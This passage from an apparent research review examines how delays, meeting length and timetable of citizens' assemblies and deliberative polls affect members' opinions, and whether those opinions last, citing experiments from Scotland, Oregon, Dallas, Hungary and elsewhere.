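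The ultimatum game has no such standard. A responder who accepts €2 is €2 richer, but refusing can express the principle that people shouldn't profit from treating others unfairly. Grimm and Mengel add that if people's later answers show what they really want, it is unclear why they answered differently at first, when they were under no time pressure.

At least some refusals seem to reflect more than passing anger. If a refusal rests on a considered principle, the person should still refuse after the anger fades. In the internet experiment, 31 of the 40 people who refused cash still refused a day later, and six who had accepted changed their minds and refused. Some of the 31 may have just wanted to be consistent, but that can't explain the six who switched.

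Another approach is to test whether people still refuse unfair offers when refusing can't hurt the proposer. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people did so even though it made the outcome more unequal. Anger explains that better than a concern for equality does. However, other experiments have found such refusals to be rare, which suggests that people usually refuse in order to punish the proposer or make the outcome more equal. People can wish to punish out of either anger or principle, so these games don't show whether anger drives most refusals.

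Each responder gains by calming down, but if everyone can be relied on to do so, treating them unfairly becomes profitable. In Maastricht, a proposer who offered €1 to someone answering at once could expect to earn nothing. With a ten-minute delay, the same offer earned an average of 66 per cent of €9, or about €5.90, which is more than the €5 from an even split. Proposers knew about the delay and made slightly lower offers, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

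An assembly could face the same problem. Suppose the city council offers a token bus service in return for dropping the car ban. Members who would have rejected it angrily on Saturday might accept it on Sunday as better than nothing. We couldn't tell from the extra day alone whether they had come to see the offer more clearly or had lost sight of a justified complaint.

### Whether delayed choices earn more respect

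People might trust a choice more if it was made after a wait, even if waiting doesn't make the choice better. Grossmann tested this with 2,702 American adults, who set rules for someone else's gamble. The player faced 25 boxes worth $20 each and chose how many to open. One randomly selected box wiped out all the winnings if opened. Opening k boxes therefore pays 20k × (1 − k/25) dollars on average, which peaks at about $125 for 12 or 13 boxes.

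On average, the rule-makers thought the player should open 9.6 boxes but set a limit of 17.5. Grossmann told them that the player would decide immediately, after a day, or immediately with the chance to revise the choice a day later, with different rule-makers told different things.

| Player's choice | Boxes the rule-makers expected | Average limit they set |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 12.2 | 17.4 |
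| After a day | 11.1 | 17.7 |
| Immediate, with a chance to revise | 10.9 | 17.3 |

Rule-makers expected players who had a day to think to choose more cautiously, and so closer to what most rule-makers considered sensible. Yet they gave those players no more freedom. The sample was large enough to rule out even a fairly small effect of the delay on the limit, so this is good evidence that rule-makers in this setting did not respect players' choices more when the players had waited.

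A fourth group of rule-makers could impose the day's wait themselves, and 39 per cent did. They didn't relax the limit in return. As a result, 78 per cent of this group restricted the player in some way, compared with 68 per cent of those who could only set a limit. Grossmann suggests that rule-makers use a wait to restrain ordinary players and a limit to stop reckless ones, but the experiment measured only what rule-makers expected of the average player, so it can't confirm this.

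The gamble also called for calm calculation, and Grossmann cautions that people might put more trust in a day's delay when someone is buying a gun. A city council might likewise give more weight to an assembly that had calmed down after a bitter argument. But the council would also be judging the members' evidence and reasons, which Grossmann's rule-makers never saw.

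## What the days of a citizens' assembly do to its members' opinions

A citizens' assembly combines thinking, breaks, nights and cooling off in one timetable. It also adds witnesses who bring new evidence and other members who argue back, both of which most of the laboratory experiments left out. If opinions move mostly while members listen to witnesses, an organiser could shorten the discussion afterwards, but if they move mostly between meetings, packing the sessions together could change the result. Many studies survey members only at the beginning and end, which can't show when opinions moved, but a few have also surveyed them along the way.

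### Before the formal discussion

In a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, twelve people considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They could recommend paving it, closing it or something in between. They first heard and questioned witnesses, then discussed the options among themselves. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the witness phase than during the discussion. They attributed this largely to "deliberation within", in which a person privately weighs reasons while listening.

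But the witness phase also came first and lasted three times as long. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) report Goodin and Niemeyer's answer to this objection in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*. If time alone had produced the changes, one might expect them to be proportional to the length of each phase and to continue steadily in one direction, but they followed neither pattern. Still, twelve people are too few to settle the matter.

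Thompson and colleagues ran a fairer test in the winter of 2013–14, with 47 jurors on juries in three Scottish towns. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to agree on principles for deciding about wind farms. Jurors heard from witnesses on the first Saturday and spent the same amount of time on discussion on the second. They filled in a survey at the start and end of both days, so the researchers could also see how their answers changed between the two Saturdays.

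The table shows the average change in each period. A minus sign means that jurors became less favourable to wind power.

| Topic | Scale | Average at the start | Witness day | Gap | Discussion day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy | −12 to 12 | 2.64 | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Wind farms in the local area | −14 to 14 | 0.17 | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Planning of wind farms | −14 to 14 | 3.85 | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

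Opinions moved most on the day with the witnesses and hardly at all in the gap between that day and the discussion day. Much of the change came from Helensburgh, where a wind farm was in the early stages of planning and the jury's support for wind power fell by seven points on the witness day. The pattern holds without Helensburgh. The juries in Coldstream and Aberfeldy together became less favourable by about 1.5 points on the witness day, 0.1 in the gap and 0.4 on the discussion day.

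The averages understate how much opinions changed in the gap between the two Saturdays. Support for wind power rose by 1.07 points in Coldstream and fell by 1.11 in Aberfeldy, about as far as Aberfeldy had moved on the witness day. These changes cancelled out in the average, though either could be due to chance in such small juries. Helensburgh's jurors also became 1.86 points more negative about planning during their gap, a statistically significant change. An average near zero also doesn't show how many individual jurors changed their minds.

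During the gap between meetings, about 88 per cent of jurors looked for more information in a handbook, in the witnesses' written answers to leftover questions, on the internet, or from friends and family. A jury that met on two consecutive days would have had little time for most of this.

Thompson and colleagues think jurors took in the evidence partly because they expected to have to defend their views later. The jurors were also already talking with one another, since they worked in small groups to choose questions for the witnesses. The first Saturday might have had less effect without the second, so it would be risky to conclude that an assembly can vote straight after hearing its witnesses.

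People who know little about wind farms also have the most to learn on the first day, whatever it contains. But Thompson and colleagues cite Canadian assemblies where the information session influenced members' attitudes the most, even though members held discussions both before and after it.

### What talking adds

To measure the effect of discussion, researchers need a comparison group that gets the information without the discussion. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish mini-public with such a group. People in the comparison group received the same information packs as the participants but never met, and their opinions changed less. However, anything that happened at the meeting could have caused the difference, and people at home may not have read the packs.

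Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, dealt with the second problem by having some people deliberate alone. In 2017, with the cooperation of two US senators, they recruited 402 of the senators' constituents to consider immigration reform. The senators didn't take part but received a report on the results. Some constituents discussed three approaches to reform in a moderated text chat, in groups of two to nine. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush. A control group received the same material but could skip it.

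The table shows some of the gains over the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of the session | 4 | 10 |
| Sense of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 7 | 4 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |

Across all 41 survey questions, group discussion had nearly twice the effect of solitary deliberation, 5.8 points compared with 3.3. Solitary deliberators may have learned more facts, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

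But the group sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, while the solitary questionnaire took 10 to 20. Part of the apparent benefit of talking could therefore come from spending about three times as long on the subject. An experimenter could check this by giving solitary participants enough material and questions to fill an hour, provided they were willing to finish.

The experiment also relied on people's own sense of whether they had changed their minds, which is a poor guide. In two Finnish mini-publics, on nuclear power and immigration, researchers compared what participants said about their opinion changes with their answers before and after. Participants mostly did not notice the changes unless they had switched sides, and they did not recognise that they had become more extreme. Some of the American constituents who felt they had changed their minds may just have found the conversation stimulating.

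### Stating a position at the start

Discussion can also change opinions through pressure to conform, and the first few minutes may affect how strong that pressure is. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, gave 122 students in Geneva about 75 minutes to discuss whether long-term foreign residents should have political rights. The students had no briefing papers or experts. They sat in twelve groups, with four groups for each of three ways of opening the discussion:

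- Everyone took a position and justified it.
- Everyone introduced themselves, and the moderator asked them not to take a position yet.
- Everyone spoke about relevant values and facts, then took a position after about 40 minutes.

| Opening | Average size of change (0–10 scale) | Average change in support | Clear gain in knowledge | Pull of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1.03 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.17 |
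| Introductions | 1.83 | −1.37 | No | 1.14 |
| Values and facts | 1.20 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.49 |

The last column shows how a student's change in opinion depended on what the rest of the group had thought beforehand. In groups that opened with introductions, each extra point of initial support among the other members raised a student's opinion by 1.14 points. The model predicts that the student's support would fall by about two points if the typical other member had started at 6, and rise by almost one if the typical other member had started at 8.5. This effect was not clearly different from zero in groups with the other two openings.

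The students who changed their minds most had learned least and followed their group most. They also made more empty remarks and raised fewer relevant points. A researcher who judged the success of deliberation by how much opinions changed would have rated the worst discussions highest.

This complicates the earlier advice to avoid a show of hands. In the experiments with headlines and garage sale boxes, answering early seemed to make people keep a poor first impression. In Geneva, stating a position early also made people change their minds less, but it seems to have protected them from the group's influence. Members of the car-ban assembly might get some of that protection without committing publicly if they wrote down their positions and reasons privately, though Baccaro and colleagues didn't test this. The Geneva study had only four groups for each opening and used no outside information,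 so its results may not carry over to an assembly that spends days with experts.

### Three and a half days or five

The most direct comparison of longer and shorter deliberations comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, a type of citizens' jury that began in Oregon in 2010. In each review, 20 to 24 citizens study an upcoming ballot measure, question advocates and experts, and then write a statement of the main facts and arguments for other voters.

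The first four reviews lasted five days. The organisers cut later ones to three and a half days because they were concerned about the cost, and researchers round this up to four. Between 2010 and 2018, a research team surveyed 318 panelists in fifteen reviews.

| | Five days | Three and a half days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 4 | 11 |
| Panelists | 96 | 222 |
| Average size of opinion change (0–4) | 1.42 | 1.12 |
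| Learned enough to make an informed decision (1–5) | 4.83 | 4.57 |

Panelists in the longer reviews changed their opinions more and felt better informed than those in the shorter ones. Controlling for party and gender barely changed these results. Both groups rated their discussions about equally thorough.

An extra day and a half of meetings went with 0.30 points more opinion change out of a possible four, or 7.5 per cent of the scale. In Geneva, the difference in opinion change between groups told by a moderator to open with introductions and groups told to open with positions was 0.80 points out of ten, or 8 per cent. The two differences are about the same size, though the settings are too different for an exact comparison.

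Even that modest difference may not be due to the extra time. All four long reviews were early, official Oregon reviews, whose statements the state mailed to every voter. Eight of the eleven short reviews were unofficial. Panelists may take the task more seriously when the state distributes their work, and opinions did change more in official reviews (1.35) than in unofficial ones (1.09). These averages imply about 1.24 for the three official short reviews, so the difference between long and short reviews shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.18 when only official ones are compared. The reviews also dealt with different measures, from casinos to rent control, and people change their minds more readily on some topics than on others.

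The comparison may also understate the advantage of the long reviews, because the reviews did not all measure opinion change the same way. In most, panelists reported their original opinion only at the end, from memory. People who do this tend to say they had been undecided, which makes their opinion seem to have changed less. All four long reviews relied on memory, whereas the five short reviews held in 2014 surveyed panelists beforehand and recorded more change as a result.

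More importantly, the figures measure how far panelists moved but not in which direction. If half of a panel moved 1.42 points towards a measure and the other half moved 1.42 points away, the average size of the change would be 1.42 points, but average support would stay the same. So the comparison suggests that a longer review may shift more opinions, but it can't show whether a shorter one would have reached a different verdict.

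In the five-day reviews, panelists who thought the group had weighed the arguments well changed their opinions more than other panelists did, but in the shorter reviews they changed them less. The researchers suggest that people may reach a turning point between the fourth and fifth day, and that a thorough but rushed process makes them hold more firmly to their existing opinions. They hadn't predicted this pattern and had only four long reviews, so it is only an idea to test.

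### Whether opinions fit the reasons behind them

Extra time might also improve people's judgment without changing their opinions much. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures that kind of improvement with a *Deliberative Reason Index*, which assumes that any two people should tend to agree on what to do about as much as they agree on what matters.

Each member rates between 20 and 40 statements about the issue and ranks a short list of options. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate. Each correlation runs from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. The index is higher when the two correlations are closer to each other across all the pairs, and random answers give a score of about zero.

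Suppose three members of the car-ban assembly rank three options. Ana puts the ban first, a fee for drivers second and no change last. Cara ranks them in the opposite order. Ben starts with the fee first, no change second and the ban last, but after the discussion he moves the ban ahead of no change. To keep the example simple, nobody's ratings of the statements change.

| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on options before | Agreement on options after |
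|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana and Cara | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Ben's reasons were close to Ana's all along, but his ranking was closer to Cara's, perhaps because a campaign slogan had put him off the ban. After the discussion, his ranking fits his reasons. The average gap between the two correlations falls from 0.73 to 0.13, so the index rises. Ana and Cara still disagree completely, but this barely lowers the index because their reasons differ almost as much as their rankings do.

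In the Queensland jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues calculated it for 19 forums lasting one to four days, and it rose in 16 of them. The design feature that made the biggest difference was *group-building*, activities at the start that prepare members to work together. Niemeyer and colleagues grade it in five steps. At the lowest, members barely meet before they start receiving information, and near the top, they work out their own rules for the discussion. Each step was associated with an increase of about 0.08 in the index, compared with about 0.12 for taking part in a forum at all. Group-building seemed to help most when the issue was complex.

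Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to do better, but each extra day was associated with a fall of about 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. This isn't strong evidence that length is unimportant, because 17 of the 19 forums lasted between three and four days. The comparison also includes only the number of meeting days, not the gaps between them, so it can't show whether holding the days closer together matters.

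The result for group-building has a similar limitation, because it mostly compares forums on different topics. A study in Uppsala, Sweden, compared two groups that discussed the same topic for three days. The index rose by 0.24 in the group that had the fullest preparation, including mindfulness exercises, and by 0.19 in the group that had only a briefing on how to deliberate. That is a small difference for two groups of fewer than thirty people. Still, the evidence gives the car-ban assembly some reason to drop a speaker before it drops the hour in which members agree on how to talk to one another, even though the first morning is an obvious place to save time because members haven't started on the issue yet.

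### Who trades places with whom

As the Fast B version of the car-ban vote showed, totals can stay the same while many members switch sides. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, look for such changes by measuring *opinion mixing*, which is how much deliberation alters the order of people from most opposed to most in favour. They use a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau):

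τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rate the car ban at 8, 5 and 2 out of ten. If each rating rises by a point, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1. It is also 1 if the ratings converge to 6, 5 and 4. If Ben and Cara swap ratings, giving 8, 2 and 5, the average and the spread stay the same, but one of the three pairs reverses and τ falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

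Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online deliberative polls held in collaboration with Meta, one in 2022 about safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. Thousands of people deliberated, while randomly chosen control groups only answered the two surveys. The table gives the typical value of τ across the questions in each poll, where a lower value means more mixing.

| Poll | Deliberated | Control | Questions with more mixing among deliberators |
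|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 32 countries | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023, four countries | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

The effect is consistent but small. About 35 per cent of pairs reversed their order without deliberation (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38 per cent with it (τ = 0.248). Most of the reordering came from people giving slightly different answers the second time. Similarly, many individual members' opinions would differ between a fast assembly and a slow one, but many would also differ between two identical slow assemblies.

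Deliberation didn't consistently increase or reduce disagreement. Among people who deliberated in 2022, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions and shrank on the rest, while in the control group it shrank on nearly every question. An organiser therefore can't assume that cutting a deliberation short will leave opinions more or less divided.

The control groups received no briefing materials, so these polls can't show whether reading or talking caused the mixing. Goyal and colleagues looked for evidence in transcripts from a third event, held in the United States in 2021 with 617 participants in 116 small groups. An AI model scored over 6,000 statements for how far they supported a proposal, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new.

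Groups whose members spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it, and so did the members of those groups who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples, but not detectably stronger when the points were new. This suggests that an organiser shouldn't save time by asking for a quick list of points without explanations. But the link might not be causal, because the briefing materials may have already persuaded members before they spoke in favour of a proposal.

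### Months between weekends

All of these mini-publics met for a few days at most. The best-known citizens' assemblies took months and used the time between meetings for work that members couldn't have done in one sitting. Members of a 2004 assembly in British Columbia, Canada, spent weekends from January to March learning about electoral systems. They held fifty public hearings around the province in May and June, then met again in the autumn to choose a system. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, cites this assembly's meetings with outside groups as an example of how members can engage with the wider public, whose trust they need.

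France's climate convention brought 150 people together for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Between sessions, legal experts could work on turning members' proposals into draft laws. Ireland's assembly dealt with climate change in two weekends in the autumn of 2017, about five weeks apart. The gap gave members time to read and talk to people at home, but left much less time for work by outside experts.

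Faster drafting could shorten some of these gaps. Public hearings are harder to hurry because they require notice and travel. None of the three assemblies had a version run on a compressed schedule for comparison, so nobody knows whether the months in between changed their recommendations.

Even after months of preparation, members can face pressure to agree at the end. Niemeyer and colleagues mention that, late in the British Columbia assembly, members came under pressure to join a consensus because a united recommendation would carry more weight in the coming referendum. A member who gives in on the last weekend may have spent most of a year forming a different opinion.

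A long timetable also affects who takes part. Lindell notes that wealthier and better-educated people find it easier to participate. Each extra weekend means more childcare to arrange and more shifts to swap. Ireland's assembly, which covered several topics over a year and a half, had to recruit replacements for members who left.

Members who drop out may hold different views from those who stay. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, some firm sceptics left one forum on climate change when they realised their views would not prevail. After they left, the group's opinions fitted together better, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index, but this was partly because the sceptics were no longer included.

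People drop out of short processes too. In Helensburgh, the recruits who did not turn up on the first Saturday were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy. That left one juror who supported it throughout and reported feeling like "the only one". Only two of the 49 people who joined the Scottish juries dropped out later, one because of illness and the other because of a move.

An assembly's conclusion can depend on who attends. Lindell describes a Finnish experiment in which citizens discussed immigration in small groups. An immigrant's presence in a group affected the other members' opinions, and the scarcity of immigrants was one reason opinions moved against immigration. If parents of young children can't manage four weekends, the car-ban assembly may hear less about crossing the road to school. A shorter assembly that kept those parents could reach a different conclusion for reasons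 unrelated to how long its members deliberated.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a short or a long assembly on the same question. To do this for the car ban, researchers would first recruit people willing to accept any of the timetables, so that the timetable didn't affect who signed up. They could then compare the four-weekend assembly with the packed version on eight consecutive days and the cut version of two weekends.

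Researchers would need to ask everyone privately for their opinions and reasons, including members who dropped out. Excluding the dropouts would repeat the mistake made in the generosity experiments, which left out players who missed the deadline.

Cost is probably the main obstacle, because the comparison would need several assemblies of each kind. Suppose about half the members support the ban, and the true difference in support between the spread-out and packed versions is ten percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 400 people per timetable, or four assemblies of a hundred, if members made up their minds independently.

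But members of an assembly influence one another and hear the same speakers on the same day, so their opinions are not independent. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of people by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each assembly and ρ (rho) measures how alike its members' opinions are compared with those of people in different assemblies. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the multiplier for assemblies of a hundred is about 6, and each timetable needs 24 of them. With juries of twenty the multiplier is about 2, and each timetable needs 39 juries, or 780 people instead of 2,400. The Citizens' Initiative Reviews had panels of about that size, and the researchers who followed them for nine years collected fifteen.

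## Whether opinions formed in deliberation last

A survey on the last day of an assembly records members' views while the speakers' arguments are fresh and members are still among the people they debated. If most members have returned to their old views a year later, their verdict may have been a product of the event rather than a settled judgment. A council that bans cars on their advice will have to defend the ban long after the assembly ends.

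If opinions formed in one weekend fade but those formed over six weekends last, two assemblies could agree on the day they finish and disagree a year later. Whether an opinion lasts doesn't show whether it is good, though, because members can forget sound reasons and people hold some prejudices for life.

### America in One Room

The most thorough follow-up is of America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas from Thursday 19 September 2019 until after lunch that Sunday. In groups of about thirteen, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and between discussions they questioned experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 voters answered the surveys but did not attend.

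*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) classed 26 of the 47 proposals on the agenda as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15 per cent of each party took the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party leaned towards its own end. By Sunday the two parties had moved closer together on 20 of the 26.

PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports some very large changes. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83 to 59 per cent. Among those with the strongest policy views, Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29 out of 100, and Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 8 to 24.

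*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020, ten months after the event. It combines answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of the change left |
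|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Two-thirds of the overall change had disappeared, and the rest seemed to disappear once the researchers compared it with changes in the control group. Feelings towards the other party had also largely returned to where they started. The averages understate how much opinions moved, because over the weekend the more conservative participants had tended to move left and the more liberal ones right. By July both groups had drifted back. Only the small change on health care remained nearly intact.

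Fishkin and colleagues expected some reversion because memories fade, people return to their usual friends and media, and the news brings new and perhaps one-sided arguments. In their view, a mini-public gives its advice when its members know the issue best, so later changes of opinion don't undermine that advice. This defence is fair if people reverted because they had forgotten the arguments, but weaker if they had originally been swayed by the friendly mood in the hotel. Researchers can't tell from the surveys which happened.

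### The votes a year later

In October 2020, the participants' voting plans for the presidential election still differed sharply from the control group's. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 59.5 to 31.3 per cent among participants, but by only 44.6 to 40.8 per cent in the control group. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to.

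Participants were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it later. Fishkin and colleagues call the overall change a "civic awakening". On their account, the weekend made people more confident and attentive, especially moderates who had taken little interest in politics. Participants then kept learning on their own and voted more in line with their policy views.

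To test this account, the researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Paying attention to the campaign, feeling worth listening to, and knowing more about politics each helped explain why participants planned to vote, but none of the three explained why they preferred Biden. The leftward shift over the weekend explained part of that preference, but it raised the chance of choosing him by only about two percentage points, or six among moderates. The gap in support for Biden was 15 points, so the awakening leaves most of it unexplained.

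Part of that gap may have existed before the participants reached Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues modeled how the control group's votes depended on their answers a year earlier, including their opinions of Trump and Biden, and used the model to predict the participants' votes. The predictions were about right for most participants, but underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with moderate policy views, especially those without a college degree.

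The difference in turnout is also less clear than it looks. About 91 per cent of participants named Biden or Trump as their choice, compared with about 86 per cent of the control group. But about 5 per cent of each group said they would not vote or would choose somebody else, so the gap arose because more people in the control group were undecided or wouldn't answer. The researchers' analysis did give much the same results when they used official records of who had voted, which supports their account.

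People who will give up a long weekend to discuss politics may also differ from people who only fill in a questionnaire. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) could account for this difference by comparing the 50 members of an Austrian citizens' assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers whom the organisers had not selected. The volunteers were already more politically engaged than the general public. After six weekends, the members knew more about the distribution of wealth than the other volunteers did, but they took part in politics slightly less and had slightly less faith in their political influence. Disslbacher and colleagues suspect that this was because the assembly was a private initiative with no official role.

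The Dallas participants' policy views predicted their votes better than the control group's views predicted theirs. This advantage was largest for the views participants held ten months after the event and smallest for those they held on the last day. The later survey was closer to the election, which partly explains its larger advantage. But the advantage was also larger for views from before the weekend than for those from the last day. These differences may be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if some last-day opinions reflected the event more than participants' settled views.

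### Other weekends

A later *America in One Room* event covered voting rules and electoral reform. More than 500 people deliberated by video for a weekend or the equivalent, and the organisers surveyed them again about three months later. The table shows some results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up study, in per cent.

| Opinion | Group | Before | End of event | Three months later |
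|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let citizens register to vote online | Republicans | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions after prison | Republicans | 35 | 57 | 48 |
| Don't let parties challenge voters and counts | Republicans | 31 | 63 | 59 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | Everyone | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | Everyone | 44 | 53 | 49 |

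Republicans kept 8 of the 18 points they had gained on online registration, but 28 of the 32 on challenges by parties. The organisers conclude that the changes had "significant staying power". However, they report only the policy changes that still differed from the control group's after three months, so it is unclear how many other changes disappeared.

Three months also gives opinions much less time to revert than ten. If the gain on online registration kept shrinking at the same rate, 18 × (8/18)^(10/3), or about one point, would remain after ten months. That is 7 per cent of the original change, compared with the 28 per cent that remained on immigration after Dallas. This is only an illustration, since opinions may well fade more slowly as time goes on, but it shows why ranking events by persistence requires allowing for how long after each event the last survey took place.

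A weekend poll in the Kaposvár district of Hungary had a longer follow-up. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, surveyed 90 of its 108 participants in August 2009, fourteen months after they had discussed unemployment and the European Union. The share who wanted benefits for everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 per cent over the weekend, but had dropped to 59 per cent by the follow-up. The share who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for all fell from 38 to 17 per cent over the weekend, but had risen to 43 per cent by the follow-up.

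Opinions changed over the weekend on four of the seven questions about employment, but only one of these changes was still detectable a year later. Support for government action even at the cost of higher taxes kept growing, from 28 per cent before the event to 34 per cent after it and 42 per cent in the last survey.

Some opinions reversed for reasons other than forgetting. Opposition to encouraging foreign investment fell from 24 to 13 per cent over the weekend, then rose to 38 per cent after the financial crisis hit Hungary and gave people reason to reconsider. On benefits and jobs, however, a control group gave much the same answers in both years, so it is more likely that an effect of the weekend had worn off.

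### Longer assemblies

Researchers have rarely followed up longer processes, but two of the exceptions concern climate policy. A citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada, met for 42 hours over six Saturdays in autumn 2012. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) surveyed the panel's members before it began, on the last day and six months later. The 108 members of Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends between January and May 2020, and *After Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Carrick and Allan) followed them until September 2022.

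The table shows the two opinions, out of five, that changed in Edmonton, and the level of concern about climate change in Britain. The last column comes from surveys of the general public conducted around the time of the final follow-up.

| Opinion | Before | Last day | Follow-up | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonton: promote renewable energy (1–4) | 3.69 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Edmonton: promote energy-efficient travel (1–4) | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
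| Britain: "very concerned" about climate change | 46% | 56% | 74% | 54% |

Opinions did not revert after either assembly the way they did after the weekend events. Edmonton's panellists started out keen on both policies, became slightly less keen and stayed that way. In Britain, assembly members' concern rose more after the assembly than during it, while the general public's concern barely changed.

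The Edmonton and British results are shakier than those from Dallas. In Edmonton, fewer than fifty panellists answered each question, and the change on travel was only borderline significant at the end of the panel. The panellists also received drafts of their report to comment on in December and January, so they were still deliberating for some of those six months. In Britain, only 62 of the 108 members answered the last survey. They had started out about as concerned as the rest, but people who lost interest in the subject may have been less likely to reply. About 45 of the 62 were very concerned. In the extreme case where none of the missing members were, the share of all 108 would be 42 per cent, slightly lower than at the start.

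The British members' belief that they had a say in what Parliament does rose during the assembly, then fell almost to its original level. In Dallas, roughly the reverse happened: policy views faded, but people's confidence in their own political opinions lasted. The British question was about Parliament, though, while the Dallas question was about the respondents themselves. Members who see a government ignore their recommendations have good reason to revise their opinion of Parliament, however long they deliberated.

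### What makes an opinion durable

Psychologists call an attitude *strong* if it lasts, resists counter-arguments and guides what people do. Effortful thought is one source of strength. In *Personality and Persuasion* (1992), Haugtvedt and Petty showed students an advertisement for an answering machine. Students who enjoy thinking and students who don't came to like the product about equally, but two days later those who enjoy thinking had kept more of their new opinion. Someone who has worked through the arguments can use them to reconstruct the opinion later, unlike someone who was persuaded because they liked the presenter.

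Whether an opinion lasts also depends on certainty, which comes in at least two kinds. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, found that people who stated an attitude repeatedly became clearer about what they thought, while people who learned that most others agreed with them became surer that they were right. Both kinds made them harder to persuade. An assembly can produce both, but the second depends on being among people who agree. A member who was sure of the car ban because everyone at the table supported it may lose that confidence when everyone at work opposes it.

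Repetition made opinions more extreme in Downing and colleagues' experiments and more secure here, two effects that are easy to confuse. An opinion can therefore last because its holder has said it many times, even if the reasons behind it have not improved.

An opinion is also harder to change when it is tied to other opinions. If a member backs the car ban because of what she believes about asthma, shop rents and her children's walk to school, one new fact about asthma won't change her mind. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) found that after participants had studied the issue online and deliberated, their answers varied less from one survey to the next and their answers to related questions were more consistent with each other. Answering the same questions several times may have contributed, since people notice their own contradictions.

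Most of these sources depend on what people do, so they could in principle fit into a packed schedule. It is far less clear whether a new attitude also needs an undisturbed period to consolidate, as a new memory seems to. The garage sale experiments suggest that a night can weaken a first impression, but they don't show that it strengthens an opinion.

### When a discredited argument comes back

A message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time. In the *sleeper effect*, people hear an argument along with a reason to distrust it, such as a biased source. At first they discount the argument. Weeks later they remember it but no longer connect it with the source, and their opinion moves towards it.

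Suppose a speaker tells the car-ban assembly that half the shops in a similar city closed after a ban, and members then learn that a car park company paid for the figures. They dismiss the claim on Saturday. By the fourth weekend, some may remember only that many shops closed somewhere, and forget why they dismissed the claim.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available experiments and found that the sleeper effect occurs only when the argument is convincing by itself and the reason for distrust is strong enough to suppress its influence at first. The effect was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source afterwards. Assembly members are probably more motivated than most audiences, and when it is one expert's word against another's, they often learn about a speaker's interests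 only when somebody asks.

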